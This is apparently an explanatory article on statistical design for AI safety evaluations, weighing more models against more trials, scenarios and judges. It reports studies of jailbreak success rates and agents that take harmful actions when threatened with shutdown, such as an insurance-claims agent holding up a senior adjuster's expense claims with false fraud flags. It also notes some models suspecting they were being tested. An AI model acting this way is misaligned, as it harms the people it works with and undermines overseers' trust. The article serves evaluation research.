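success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The parameter α controls how quickly the remaining failures disappear. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, and extra attempts raise the attacker's success rate only slowly.

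The version that worked best in most cases starts from the success rate measured after n attempts and needs only α:

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 84% would succeed within 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive baseline was off by 12.04 points. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, which doesn't change the comparison.)

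Results from one attempt can be a poor guide to results over many. In one comparison, an attack method that succeeded less often than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the 15th. A team that ran each request only once would rank the two methods in the wrong order for a persistent attacker.

With SABER, though, 50 attempts per request gave almost as precise estimates of the two parameters as 1,000 did in a simulation with 159 requests. The variance of the estimates is also inversely proportional to the number of requests, so after about 50 attempts per request it is probably better to add requests.

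The method doesn't work if every attempt fails, because there is no curve to fit. The team can then only bound the success rate with the rule of three. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted parameters apply only to the chosen set of requests, attack method, model and judge. The parameters can't be used to predict what another model would do.

### When the question is whether models differ

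A team may care less about the average effect of the warning than about whether it works on some models and not others. Raudenbush and Liu test this by comparing the variance of the measured effects with the variance that trial noise alone would produce, which is 4σ²/n. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the ratio should be close to 1. Otherwise, the expected ratio is:

1 + nτ² / (4σ²)

Running more trials per model increases this ratio, whereas adding models only makes it easier to distinguish from 1. Raudenbush and Liu conclude that adding people at each site raises the power of this test somewhat more efficiently than adding sites. With only four sites, the test's power approaches 100% as the number of people per site grows, while the power to detect the average effect levels off.

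The table uses their medium effect variance (τ² = 0.10, with σ² = 1) and 1,600 trials in every design. The last column repeats the power to detect a small average effect of 0.2.

| Design | Expected ratio | Power to detect that effects differ | Power to detect the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models × 400 trials | 11 | 87% | 14% |
| 8 models × 200 trials | 6 | 94% | 29% |
| 16 models × 100 trials | 3.5 | 95% | 52% |
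| 40 models × 40 trials | 2 | 92% | 79% |
| 80 models × 20 trials | 1.5 | 81% | 90% |

The 4-model design is nearly useless for measuring the average effect but good at showing that the effect varies between models. An intermediate number, about 8 to 16 models, is best for showing this variation, because the test also works less well when there are very few effects to compare.

When the budget is smaller, a study that is good for detecting the average effect can be bad for detecting how much the effect varies across sites. One design that Raudenbush and Liu optimized for detecting the average effect has 50 sites with 8 people each. It has 77% power to detect an average effect of 0.3 but only 22% power to detect a medium effect variance.

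A few models with many trials each can also show that a warning works better on some models than on others, but the team would need more models to estimate what range of effects to expect. Even with enough trials to make noise negligible, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate with four models, and from about 0.7 to 1.5 times with 16.

### When the tested models are the only ones of interest

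The calculations that favor more models treat the tested models as a random sample, but researchers usually choose the newest models, the most widely used ones or the ones they can access. For this reason, Solomon Messing treats models as fixed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

If the tested models are the whole group of interest, the choice of models adds no error. Only trial noise remains, and the team can make it as small as it likes by running more trials. If the team instead tests J models picked at random from a group of N, the variance from the choice of models is multiplied by 1 − J/N. In the invented experiment with τ at 5 points, testing 4 models from a group of 8 gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for a very large group.

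This is a strong argument when, for example, a regulator wants to know about the five most popular chatbots. Treating them as a random sample would make the intervals needlessly wide. In Messing's simulations, when the target is a fixed panel of judge models, intervals that allow for generalizing to new judges cover the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Messing also recommends reporting how much the result varies between models alongside the average, which would let readers see when the average hides large differences.

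A fixed set of models goes out of date quickly. In the 100-scenario evaluation, the rate of attempted attacks was 60% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. It rose across three OpenAI models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the newer Claude models more often suspected an alignment test, and that GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so some of these differences may not reflect how the models would behave in real use. Still, 500 runs on Mythos 5 measured its rate in those scenarios to within a few points but gave almost no indication of the next version's rate.

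### What a unanimous result says about other models

Many papers test a handful of models, find an effect in all of them and conclude that it is widespread. More trials per model make each finding more certain, but they don't strengthen the inference to other models.

Suppose every model in a random sample of J models clearly shows the effect. If the effect exists in a share g of all models, the chance of finding it in all J is g^J. The one-sided 95% lower bound on prevalence is the value of g at which this chance is 5%.

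| Models tested, all showing the effect | 95% lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

This is the rule of three with models in place of trials. If all 10 models tested show the effect, a quarter of all models might still lack it. Five out of five is only just enough to say that most models have it, and running 10,000 trials on each wouldn't strengthen that conclusion. These bounds are also optimistic, because models from the same developer are often closely related and may provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

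Ince and colleagues estimate prevalence in a similar way but allow for false positives. They test each individual separately and count the significant results. If g is the prevalence and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, the expected share of significant results is g + 0.05 × (1 − g). They set this equal to the observed share and solve for g. The correction lowers the bound for 10 out of 10 from 74% to 73%, and for 5 out of 5 from 55% to 53%.

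In one simulation, all 20 participants had a brain response to a stimulus, but its timing varied from person to person. Averaging across people showed no effect at any moment. Testing each person separately detected the effect in everyone and gave an estimated population prevalence between 85% and 100%. A safety team could face the same situation if every model reacts badly to some pressure, but each at a different point in a long task.

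Testing individuals separately only works if each one gets enough trials. In another simulation, almost everyone had a non-zero effect, but with 20 trials per person only 11 of 50 people showed a significant one, which gives an estimated prevalence of about 18%. In the invented experiment, if the warning lowered the rate by 10 points on every model, then with 40 models and 50 trials each, about 7 models would typically show a significant drop. A reader could easily conclude that the warning works on about one model in eight.

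With 500 trials per model, the team would probably find the drop in three or all four of its models, but even finding it in all four would give a lower bound on prevalence of only 47%. To estimate prevalence well, a team needs enough trials to get a clear result for each model, and then as many models as its budget allows.

Comparing prevalence between two groups takes an even larger sample. Ince and colleagues simulated a group of 60 people, 45 of whom tested positive, and a group of 40, 11 of whom did. The estimated difference in prevalence was 49 percentage points, with an interval from 29 to 67. A comparison of open and proprietary models would need 100 models to be that precise.

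## The case for more scenarios and judges

A team can increase the number of trials per model, n, by adding new scenarios (situations for the model to work through) or by running old ones again. With S scenarios and r runs of each scenario in each of the two conditions, a model gets n = 2Sr trials. The 500 trials per model in the invented experiment could be 250 scenarios, each run once with the warning and once without, or five scenarios, each run 50 times with the warning and 50 times without.

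Both versions use 500 trials, but they measure different things. A warning might work well when breaking the rule means forwarding a confidential file, but do nothing when it means using a colleague's password. Repeating the file scenario fifty times gives a precise estimate of the warning's effect there, but doesn't show whether it works in the password scenario. The replay of the Mythos 5 incident had the same limitation.

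Psychologists have the same problem with words and faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe a memory researcher who averages each participant's score over a word list and then tests those averages. The test accounts for the choice of participants but not the choice of words, so it produces far too many false positives if the conclusion is about words in general. Judd and colleagues think this explains many failed replications. Similarly, when every model faces the same few scenarios, a t test on one measured effect per model doesn't account for the choice of scenarios.

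### Sampling models and scenarios together

If every model runs every scenario in both conditions, the variance of the average effect has four parts:

variance of the average effect = τ_M²/J + τ_S²/S + τ_MS²/(JS) + 2σ²/(JSr)

- τ_M² is how much the effect varies between models, averaged over scenarios. It was simply τ² when scenarios didn't come into it.
- τ_S² is how much the effect varies between scenarios, averaged over models.
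- τ_MS² is what remains when a particular model responds unusually to the warning in a particular scenario.
- σ² is now the variance between repeats of one scenario, on one model, in one condition.

The last term is the old trial error, 4σ²/(nJ), with 2Sr in place of n. Some scenarios provoke more misbehavior than others, but these differences don't appear in the formula because each scenario runs both with and without the warning, so they cancel.

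Suppose that all three τ values are 5 percentage points and σ² is still 0.125. The table gives variances in squared percentage points.

| Models × scenarios × repeats | Total trials | Model error | Scenario error | Model-by-scenario error | Trial error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 × 50 | 2,000 | 6.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 points |
| 40 × 5 × 5 | 2,000 | 0.63 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 2.9 points |
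| 400 × 5 × 5 | 20,000 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.3 points |
| 40 × 25 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 2.0 points |

Going from 4 models to 40, at ten times the cost, only lowers the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.3. No number of models would bring it below 2.2, because the error from using only five scenarios stays the same until the team writes more. Spreading the original 2,000 trials over 25 scenarios gives a lower standard error than running 20,000 trials on five.

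Scenarios matter just as much for a claim about one named model. Its measured effect has a variance of (τ_S² + τ_MS²)/S + 2σ²/(Sr). With 500 trials, the standard error is about 4.5 points with five scenarios and about 3.2 with 250. Five scenarios with unlimited repeats would also give about 3.2. The earlier figure of 3.2 points for a single model with 500 trials is therefore right only if the warning works about equally well in every scenario or the team uses a great many scenarios.

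### The limit on power

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, analyzed statistical power in experiments where a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as words or pictures. In crossed designs, where all participants respond to the same stimuli, power typically approaches a maximum below 100% as researchers add participants, although they usually expect it to approach 100%. That maximum depends on the stimuli and can be low.

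A weaker version of the warning shows how small. Suppose it lowers the harmful-action rate by 5 points on average, and the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with unlimited models and unlimited trials, a t test across scenarios has the following power:

| Scenarios | Maximum power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 25 | over 99% |

If the effect varied twice as much between scenarios, 80% power would require about 34 scenarios, just under the 35 in *AM-Bench*.

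The same three psychologists argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that a replication should use new but comparable stimuli, and often more of them than the original used. This advice applies to a lab that reruns another lab's scenarios on newer models. If a scenario contains an obviously fake email address, every new model will see it too, and a successful rerun can't rule out that the effect depends on it.

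### What repeats can and can't do

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, worked out how many repeats are worth running. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool and asks how precisely the average score estimates the model's score on the whole pool. The variance of the average is:

(variance between questions + noise within a question / r) / number of questions

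Repeats reduce only the noise within a question. Once that noise is much smaller than the variance between questions, more repeats barely improve the precision of the overall estimate.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking each question r times instead of once multiplies the variance of the mean score by (1 + 2/r)/3. The last column shows the effect of making the same number of model calls, each on a new question.

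| Repeats per question | Variance with repeats | Variance with new questions instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 44% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 33% | approaches 0% |

Two repeats cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number cuts it by more than two-thirds.

Repeats are still worthwhile when a team can't get more questions. In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would lower it to about 6.6, and ten times as many questions, asked once each, would lower it to about 4.2.

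The small numbers in Miller's example don't apply to the warning experiment, where the effect varies much less between scenarios than difficulty varies between benchmark questions. For a single model, trial noise and scenario variation are equal at 50 repeats per scenario, so a team with one model and five scenarios should repeat each scenario many times. With 40 models, a single repeat already gives each scenario 40 trials per condition, and trial noise and scenario variation are equal at two or three repeats.

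Running at least two repeats in some cells also helps, because with one trial per cell a researcher can't tell whether a model reliably ignores the warning in one scenario or did so once by chance. Judd and colleagues make the equivalent point about people observed only once in each condition.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeats. In a true-or-false version of the example, a temperature of zero rounds each question's success rate to 0 or 1. This removes the noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Only new questions can reduce this added variance, whereas repeats could have averaged away the noise.

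#### What later work added

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. Repeating the questions can remove all of the error in an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed, but it reduces the error in an estimate of generalized accuracy only up to a point. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

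NIST also used multilevel models to split the variance in the results of 22 language models. A set of these models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but their performance also varied more between questions on that task. Extra budget would be better spent on new questions for the table task, while repeats would be more useful on the fallacy task. The average score doesn't show this difference, so a team needs to run a pilot with a few repeats to find it.

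Other results confirm that the number of questions tends to limit precision before the number of trials does. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to differences between questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for new questions and then for new wordings of the prompt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates how dependably AI models succeed when they attempt a task many times. With 30 tasks and five trials each, its intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they include the uncertainty from having only 30 tasks.

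#### Templates and variants

Many teams would like to get more scenarios without writing them, for instance by having a program swap the names and details in a few originals. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this for a mathematics benchmark, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school-level word problems into templates in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each template with different names, numbers and surface details.

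With all 100 templates, a model's accuracy in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points. Differences between templates accounted for 93% of the variance. Going from 5 versions per template to 10 reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 reduced it by 3%. Adding more versions could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

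Ranking the models was much easier. The ranking from ten templates had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all 100, presumably because every model gets the same templates and a hard one lowers all their scores.

This is a capability benchmark, and safety scenarios may behave differently. Enevoldsen and colleagues also note that each version would be more informative if its problem structure were different. But a team that generates 500 variants of five scenarios by changing the company name and file name should probably count them as five scenarios.

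### When a model grades the answers

In some experiments, software logs the outcome, such as whether the agent sent the file, but in others a judge model usually decides whether an answer was harmful. Judges differ in how strict they are, which adds another source of error that more scenarios don't reduce.

Messing measured this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the nonprofit that also funded the work. Four models responded to 36 prompts on hazards such as hate speech and self-harm, which left 141 usable prompt-response pairs. Three judges rated every pair. They considered about 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mostly on the other 6%, where it was unclear whether a refusal was good enough.

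| Source | Share of variance in the benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | about 6% |

The judges account for 73% in total. Three judges are too few to estimate this share accurately, though it stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

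Messing then projected the standard error for 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cuts the standard error by 49% compared with grading each item once with one judge, at 9 times the cost. A full design with three judges, five versions and eight repeats costs 120 times as much and reduces the error by only another 5%. Each repeat is the same judge grading the same response again, so the projection doesn't cover the value of running the tested model again.

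Collecting more data with a single judge can make confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrow around that judge's opinion. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. With one judge and one set of instructions, the 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons but contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000.

Using more judges needn't cost more. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating judges so that each grades an equal share of the responses and differences in their average strictness cancel out. They had five models answer 80 conversational questions and grade one another. With five gradings per question, using a single judge throughout ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated reruns, compared with 20% under rotation. The panel's average is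 only a stand-in for the truth, so any bias that all five judges share would remain.

#### Do judges matter when comparing two conditions?

The 43.8% applies to a benchmark score, but the warning experiment measures a difference. If the same judge grades the runs with and without the warning and is equally strict with both, its strictness cancels out. So the judge problem is probably smaller in most two-condition experiments than Messing's table suggests.

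But a judge's bias doesn't always cancel between conditions, because a judge may be strict with some responses and lenient with others. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B tied at 8.02 out of 10 when Qwen was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, Gemini scored 8.68 and Qwen 5.99. A judge could also be lenient with any run in which the agent mentions the warning, even if the agent then breaks the rule. This adds another term to the formula, the variance of the measured effect between judges divided by the number of judges. A team can reduce this term by rotating judges across scenarios, as long as the same judge grades both conditions of each scenario.

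### What more scenarios leave untouched

Adding scenarios of the same kind reduces sampling error but does not improve coverage. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech. Its estimates can be very precise and still miss part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The results of agent experiments also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. It defined reliability as the share, from 0 to 1, of the variance in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. Most of the nine benchmarks it studied in detail used only two scaffolds. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same sort would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. For one web-browsing benchmark,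 which already had 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, helped much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Likewise, if a safety team's claim is about agents in general, the team would do better with a few scenarios each from office work, coding and customer service than with many from office work alone. If the claim is about one model in one scaffold, as it would be for a product, the scaffold is part of what the team is testing. Hardy and colleagues found that the benchmarks ranked such fixed combinations very reliably, with a reliability of 0.94 or above.

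If the 4-model design in the worked example used 250 scenarios once each, its standard error would be about 3.0 points, compared with 3.9 for five scenarios repeated 50 times each. Adding scenarios or judges does not reduce the variance between models, so no number of scenarios would bring the standard error below the 2.5-point floor for four models unless the team treats those models as a fixed set.

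## How much models differ in published safety data

The choice between more models and more trials depends heavily on the effect variance τ². Extra trials do as well as extra models when τ² is close to zero, but soon stop helping when it is large. The invented experiment assumed a τ of 5 percentage points for the effect of the warning and a ρ of 0.1 for the baseline rate. Several studies from 2026 tested enough models to show whether such values are realistic.

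### Ten models in 35 workplace scenarios

*AM-Bench*, by Zhang and colleagues, measures how often AI agents choose a harmful action to protect themselves or their goals. In each scenario, the agent does routine tasks and comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, weaken its model or take away its tools, and an opportunity to respond by improper means. In one scenario, an agent that reviews insurance claims learns that a senior adjuster wants it decommissioned. It then has to process that adjuster's own expense claims, which it could hold up with unfounded fraud flags.

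The study used one scenario for each combination of seven industries and five kinds of threat. Other versions left out the threat, the opportunity, or both. Ten models each gave 25 responses per scenario, or 875 per model in each condition.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Effect of adding the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | +27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 35.1% | +19.5 |
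| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% | +5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 18.4% | +14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 1.9% | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
| **Average** | **24.3%** | **17.2%** | **+7.1** |

The rates for each model come from the paper. The averages, standard errors and variances here are fresh calculations from those rates.

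When both the threat and the opportunity are present, the ten models' rates have a standard deviation of 21.4 points. The average of 24.3% therefore has a standard error of 21.4/√10, or 6.8 points. Pooling all 8,750 responses as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.46 points, which is about 15 times too small for a claim about models in general.

The between-model variance is 0.0457 and the average within-model variance is 0.1426, so ρ is 0.243. With 875 responses per model, the design effect is about 213, and the 8,750 responses are worth about 41 independent ones. Fifty responses per model, 500 in total, would have been worth about 39.

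### The effect of adding a threat

The last column, which shows the effect of adding the threat, matters more to a team testing a warning. The threat raises the rate by 7.1 points on average, but the ten effects have a standard deviation of 10.2 points, and three are negative.

If the 17,500 responses in the two conditions were independent, the increase would have a z score of about 12, leaving almost no doubt that it was real. Treating the model as the independent unit gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a t statistic of 2.2, just short of the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level with ten models. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 14.4 points. The average increase is probably real, but it could be tiny or twice the estimate.

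Trial noise explains almost none of this spread. With 875 responses in each condition, noise alone would produce a variance of about 3 squared points in the measured effects, but the actual variance is 104. The ratio is about 34, and it would be near 1 if the threat affected every model equally. Subtracting the noise leaves a τ of about 10 points, twice the value in the invented experiment. In units of the within-model standard deviation, the average effect is 0.19 and τ² is about 0.075, close to the 0.2 and 0.10 in Raudenbush and Liu's worked example.

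If the true values match these estimates, ten models give about 50% power to detect the average effect. Unlimited trials on the same ten models would reduce the standard error from 3.22 points to 3.18 and raise power to about 52%. Reaching 80% power would take about 18 models. The researchers ran 1,750 trials per model, but trial noise and differences between models would contribute equally to the variance at about 53. The best number of trials also depends on what models and trials cost.

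The figure of 18 is rough because ten models give only a loose estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 7 to 19 points, which corresponds to a range of 10 to 56 models.

Adding the opportunity when the threat is already present has a much clearer effect, raising the rate by 16.3 points on average, with an interval from 6.8 to 25.9. This effect varies even more between models than the threat's effect does, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points, but the average is large enough to establish with ten models. The rate fell only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.2 points.

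### How far to trust these estimates

The three negative effects are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.4 mini's drop of 3.8 points has a standard error of about 1.8. Trial noise alone would rarely produce a drop that large in a given model, but it is less surprising as the lowest of ten results. GPT-5.4 nano's drop of 1.7 is within its noise, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's amounts to a couple of responses. Zhang and colleagues are reluctant to dismiss the pattern in mini and nano because the two models come from the same family and generation. The effect clearly differs in size across models, from almost nothing in GPT-5.5 to 27.6 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

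The rates are also heavily skewed, which makes the t test's bell-curve assumption doubtful. The two Gemini models account for two-thirds of the summed effect, and without them the average falls from 7.1 points to 3.0. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the order of the effects without assuming a bell curve, gives a p-value of about 0.06, close to the t test's 0.055. The models still differ widely when the effect is measured as a change in the odds of misbehavior. The odds rise by about half on average, but they nearly quadruple for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fall by a quarter for GPT-5.4 mini, and t drops to about 2.0.

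The researchers chose ten well-known models from five developers, all available through a commercial interface, rather than sampling models at random. They left out the Llama and Qwen families. Four of the ten models come from OpenAI, so the number of independent models may be less than ten. If the average effect is estimated for these ten models only, its interval narrows to about 6 to 8 points.

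None of these intervals includes the error that comes from the choice of scenarios. The researchers wrote the scenarios to be realistic, and they caution that five per industry may not represent that industry. Results also vary widely between scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 96% of its responses to one legal scenario and 4% of its responses to another. Some of the apparent variation between models may therefore come from how particular models react to particular scenarios. If the threat's effect on a given model varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, that alone would account for 30²/35, or about 26 squared points, roughly a quarter of the estimated τ².

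One judge, GPT-5 mini, graded every response. On a sample of 105, it agreed well with a human expert on misbehavior (κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.79), but it often labeled neutral phrases as malicious. That could inflate the measured effect, because only an agent that has learned of its coming shutdown can remark on it.

### A similar spread in 30 models

A larger study gives almost the same intraclass correlation. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as excluding disabled candidates from a hiring process. The models had tools for actions such as filtering candidates, deleting files and sending messages, and another model judged whether each tool call did the requested harm. The researchers crossed the requests with five languages, six kinds of social pressure and two system prompts, which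 gave 6,480 trials per model.

Harmful-action rates ranged from 0% in three models to 46% in Qwen3-14B. Calculated as before, the average is 8.2%, with a standard error of 2.4 points across models, or 0.06 points if all 194,368 usable trials are treated as independent. The intraclass correlation is about 0.23, so those trials give about as much information as 133 independent ones. The correlation is close to the 0.24 from the other benchmark partly by chance, because the tasks and most of the models were different, but both values are more than twice the 0.1 in the invented experiment.

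The skew is even stronger here. The median model acted harmfully in only 1.4% of trials, and five of the 30 models, all from the Llama and Qwen families, account for 70% of the harmful actions. A team that tested only four of the 30 could easily include none of those five or two of them, and its average would depend mostly on how many it included.

Bonás and colleagues avoided the pooling mistake when they tested whether models behave worse in other languages than in English. They computed one difference per model on matched requests and ran a Wilcoxon test on the 30 differences. Under a system prompt that told models to refuse unethical requests, 14 models had a higher harmful-action rate in Hindi than in English, 4 had a lower rate and 12 tied, mostly at zero. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In Mandarin, 7 models did worse than in English,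 9 did better and 14 tied, and the difference was not significant.

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, taking the harmful action in 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones. Testing only that model would have given very strong evidence of a large language effect that most of the other 29 models don't show.

### Effects that change direction

Many of the differences in the Mandarin comparison are small, so some of the reversals may be noise. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of jailbreak prompts by a different team from the one behind *AM-Bench*, found reversals far too large to be noise. The team translated 315 harmful requests into ten languages and sent each version ten times to 61 model configurations. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million or so responses as safe or unsafe.

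Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek ones and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. Earlier work had led researchers to expect the weakest safeguards in low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text, such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. GPT models often fitted that expectation.

The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, with about 50,000 responses in each language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in other languages only because it had failed to understand the questions, but excluding those responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

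Averaged over all 61 configurations, English was the most unsafe language, largely because of Grok. Even with millions of trials and very narrow intervals, a team with access only to GPT models would probably have reported that safety weakens in low-resource languages, and a team with access only to Grok would have reported the opposite.

Counting configurations as separate models can mislead. The study's 61 configurations are 16 base models, each run at up to four settings of temperature and top-p (another control on randomness). Differences between base models accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the configurations' estimated overall safety scores, so four settings of one model were close to one model tested four times. When the researchers refitted with one setting per model, 6 of 16 models showed the reversal, nearly the same share as 22 of 61 configurations.

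But treating the configurations as 61 independent models would put the share with the reversal between about 25% and 49%, while 16 models give a wider range of about 18% to 61%. Several of the 16 are closely related, such as a preview and a final version of the same Gemini model, so the true range is probably wider still.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on *XSafety*, another set of multilingual prompts, with 53 of the configurations. Again 22 were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had left it. The second run used each prompt only once, so it was noisier. Even so, the direction of the language effect seems to depend on the combination of model and prompts, so a team would need to vary both.

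Two other studies found effects that differ in kind between models. *SameFact* (2026) measured how strongly a safety fact changes a model's first action, and varied both the framing and the set of choices. Qwen was 13.1 points more sensitive to the fact with one set of choices than with the other (95% interval 10.8 to 15.4), and GLM was 3.7 points more sensitive. The same change made Mistral 4.3 points less sensitive and Gemma 6.3 points less sensitive. All four intervals exclude zero, so noise is an unlikely explanation for these reversals, whereas it could explain GPT-5.4 mini's drop in the threat experiment.

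*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether four small models share the human tendency to believe repeated statements, which matters for simulations of misinformation. The models scrolled through simulated news feeds in which one statement kept reappearing, then rated how true it was. Gemma, Qwen and Llama rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, but GPT-5-nano did not.

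Even the three models that rated repeated statements as truer differed from one another. Gemma's ratings rose most for truth. Qwen also rated repeated statements as more important and more interesting, which looks like a general preference for the familiar, while Llama's ratings on such scales fell. An earlier experiment on a single model, since retired, found an increase for truth alone, and only Gemma came close to reproducing that result. The study collected 336,000 ratings, but they came from four models, so it has four data points on how language models in general respond to repetition.

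### Cases where models respond alike

Models sometimes react in much the same way, and then a handful can be enough. Cartagena and Teixeira compared a system prompt that stressed safety with one that encouraged tool use. The safety prompt raised the rate of safe tool calls in all six of their models. The gains varied a lot but were all large, from 21 points for the Claude model (74% to 95%) to 57 points for GPT-5.2 (16% to 73%), with the other four between 29 and 45. A t test on the six gains would give a t statistic above 6, so the average effect would be clear even though each configuration ran only three times. More models would mainly help to estimate its size, since the confidence interval from six would extend 12 to 14 points either side of the average.

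*Workerville* (2026) tested six models under 16 configurations of an organizational setting and ranked the configurations by how often each model disclosed information without authorization. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so configurations that led one model to leak more tended to do the same for the others. The rankings agreed less for deviations in production work, where the lowest correlation was about 0.30. Rank correlation does not measure the size of an effect, however, so two models can have identical rankings even if one reacts three times as strongly.

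*SameFact* shows that a set of models can respond consistently to one factor but not to another. The change in framing increased sensitivity in all six models, by 8 to 29 points. The table shows both *SameFact* factors alongside the two from the threat experiment. The average column and those after it are calculated from the published rates, with one effect per model.

| Change | Source | Models | Average effect | Standard deviation across models | Models with the opposite sign | Models needed for 80% power |
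|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a threat | Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 3 | about 18 |
| Adding an opportunity | Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 1 | about 8 |
| Framing | *SameFact* | 6 | 14.9 | 7.6 | 0 | about 5 |
| Set of choices | *SameFact* | 6 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 3 | about 48 |

The number of models a team needs depends on the spread relative to the average effect, so a small effect with a moderate spread can require more models than a large effect with a large spread. The standard deviations in the table range from about 8 to 13 points, while the averages differ by a factor of more than three. In these four cases, the number of models needed therefore depends more on the average effect than on the spread. The estimates based on six models are very rough, and the estimate of 48 in particular could be much too high or too low.

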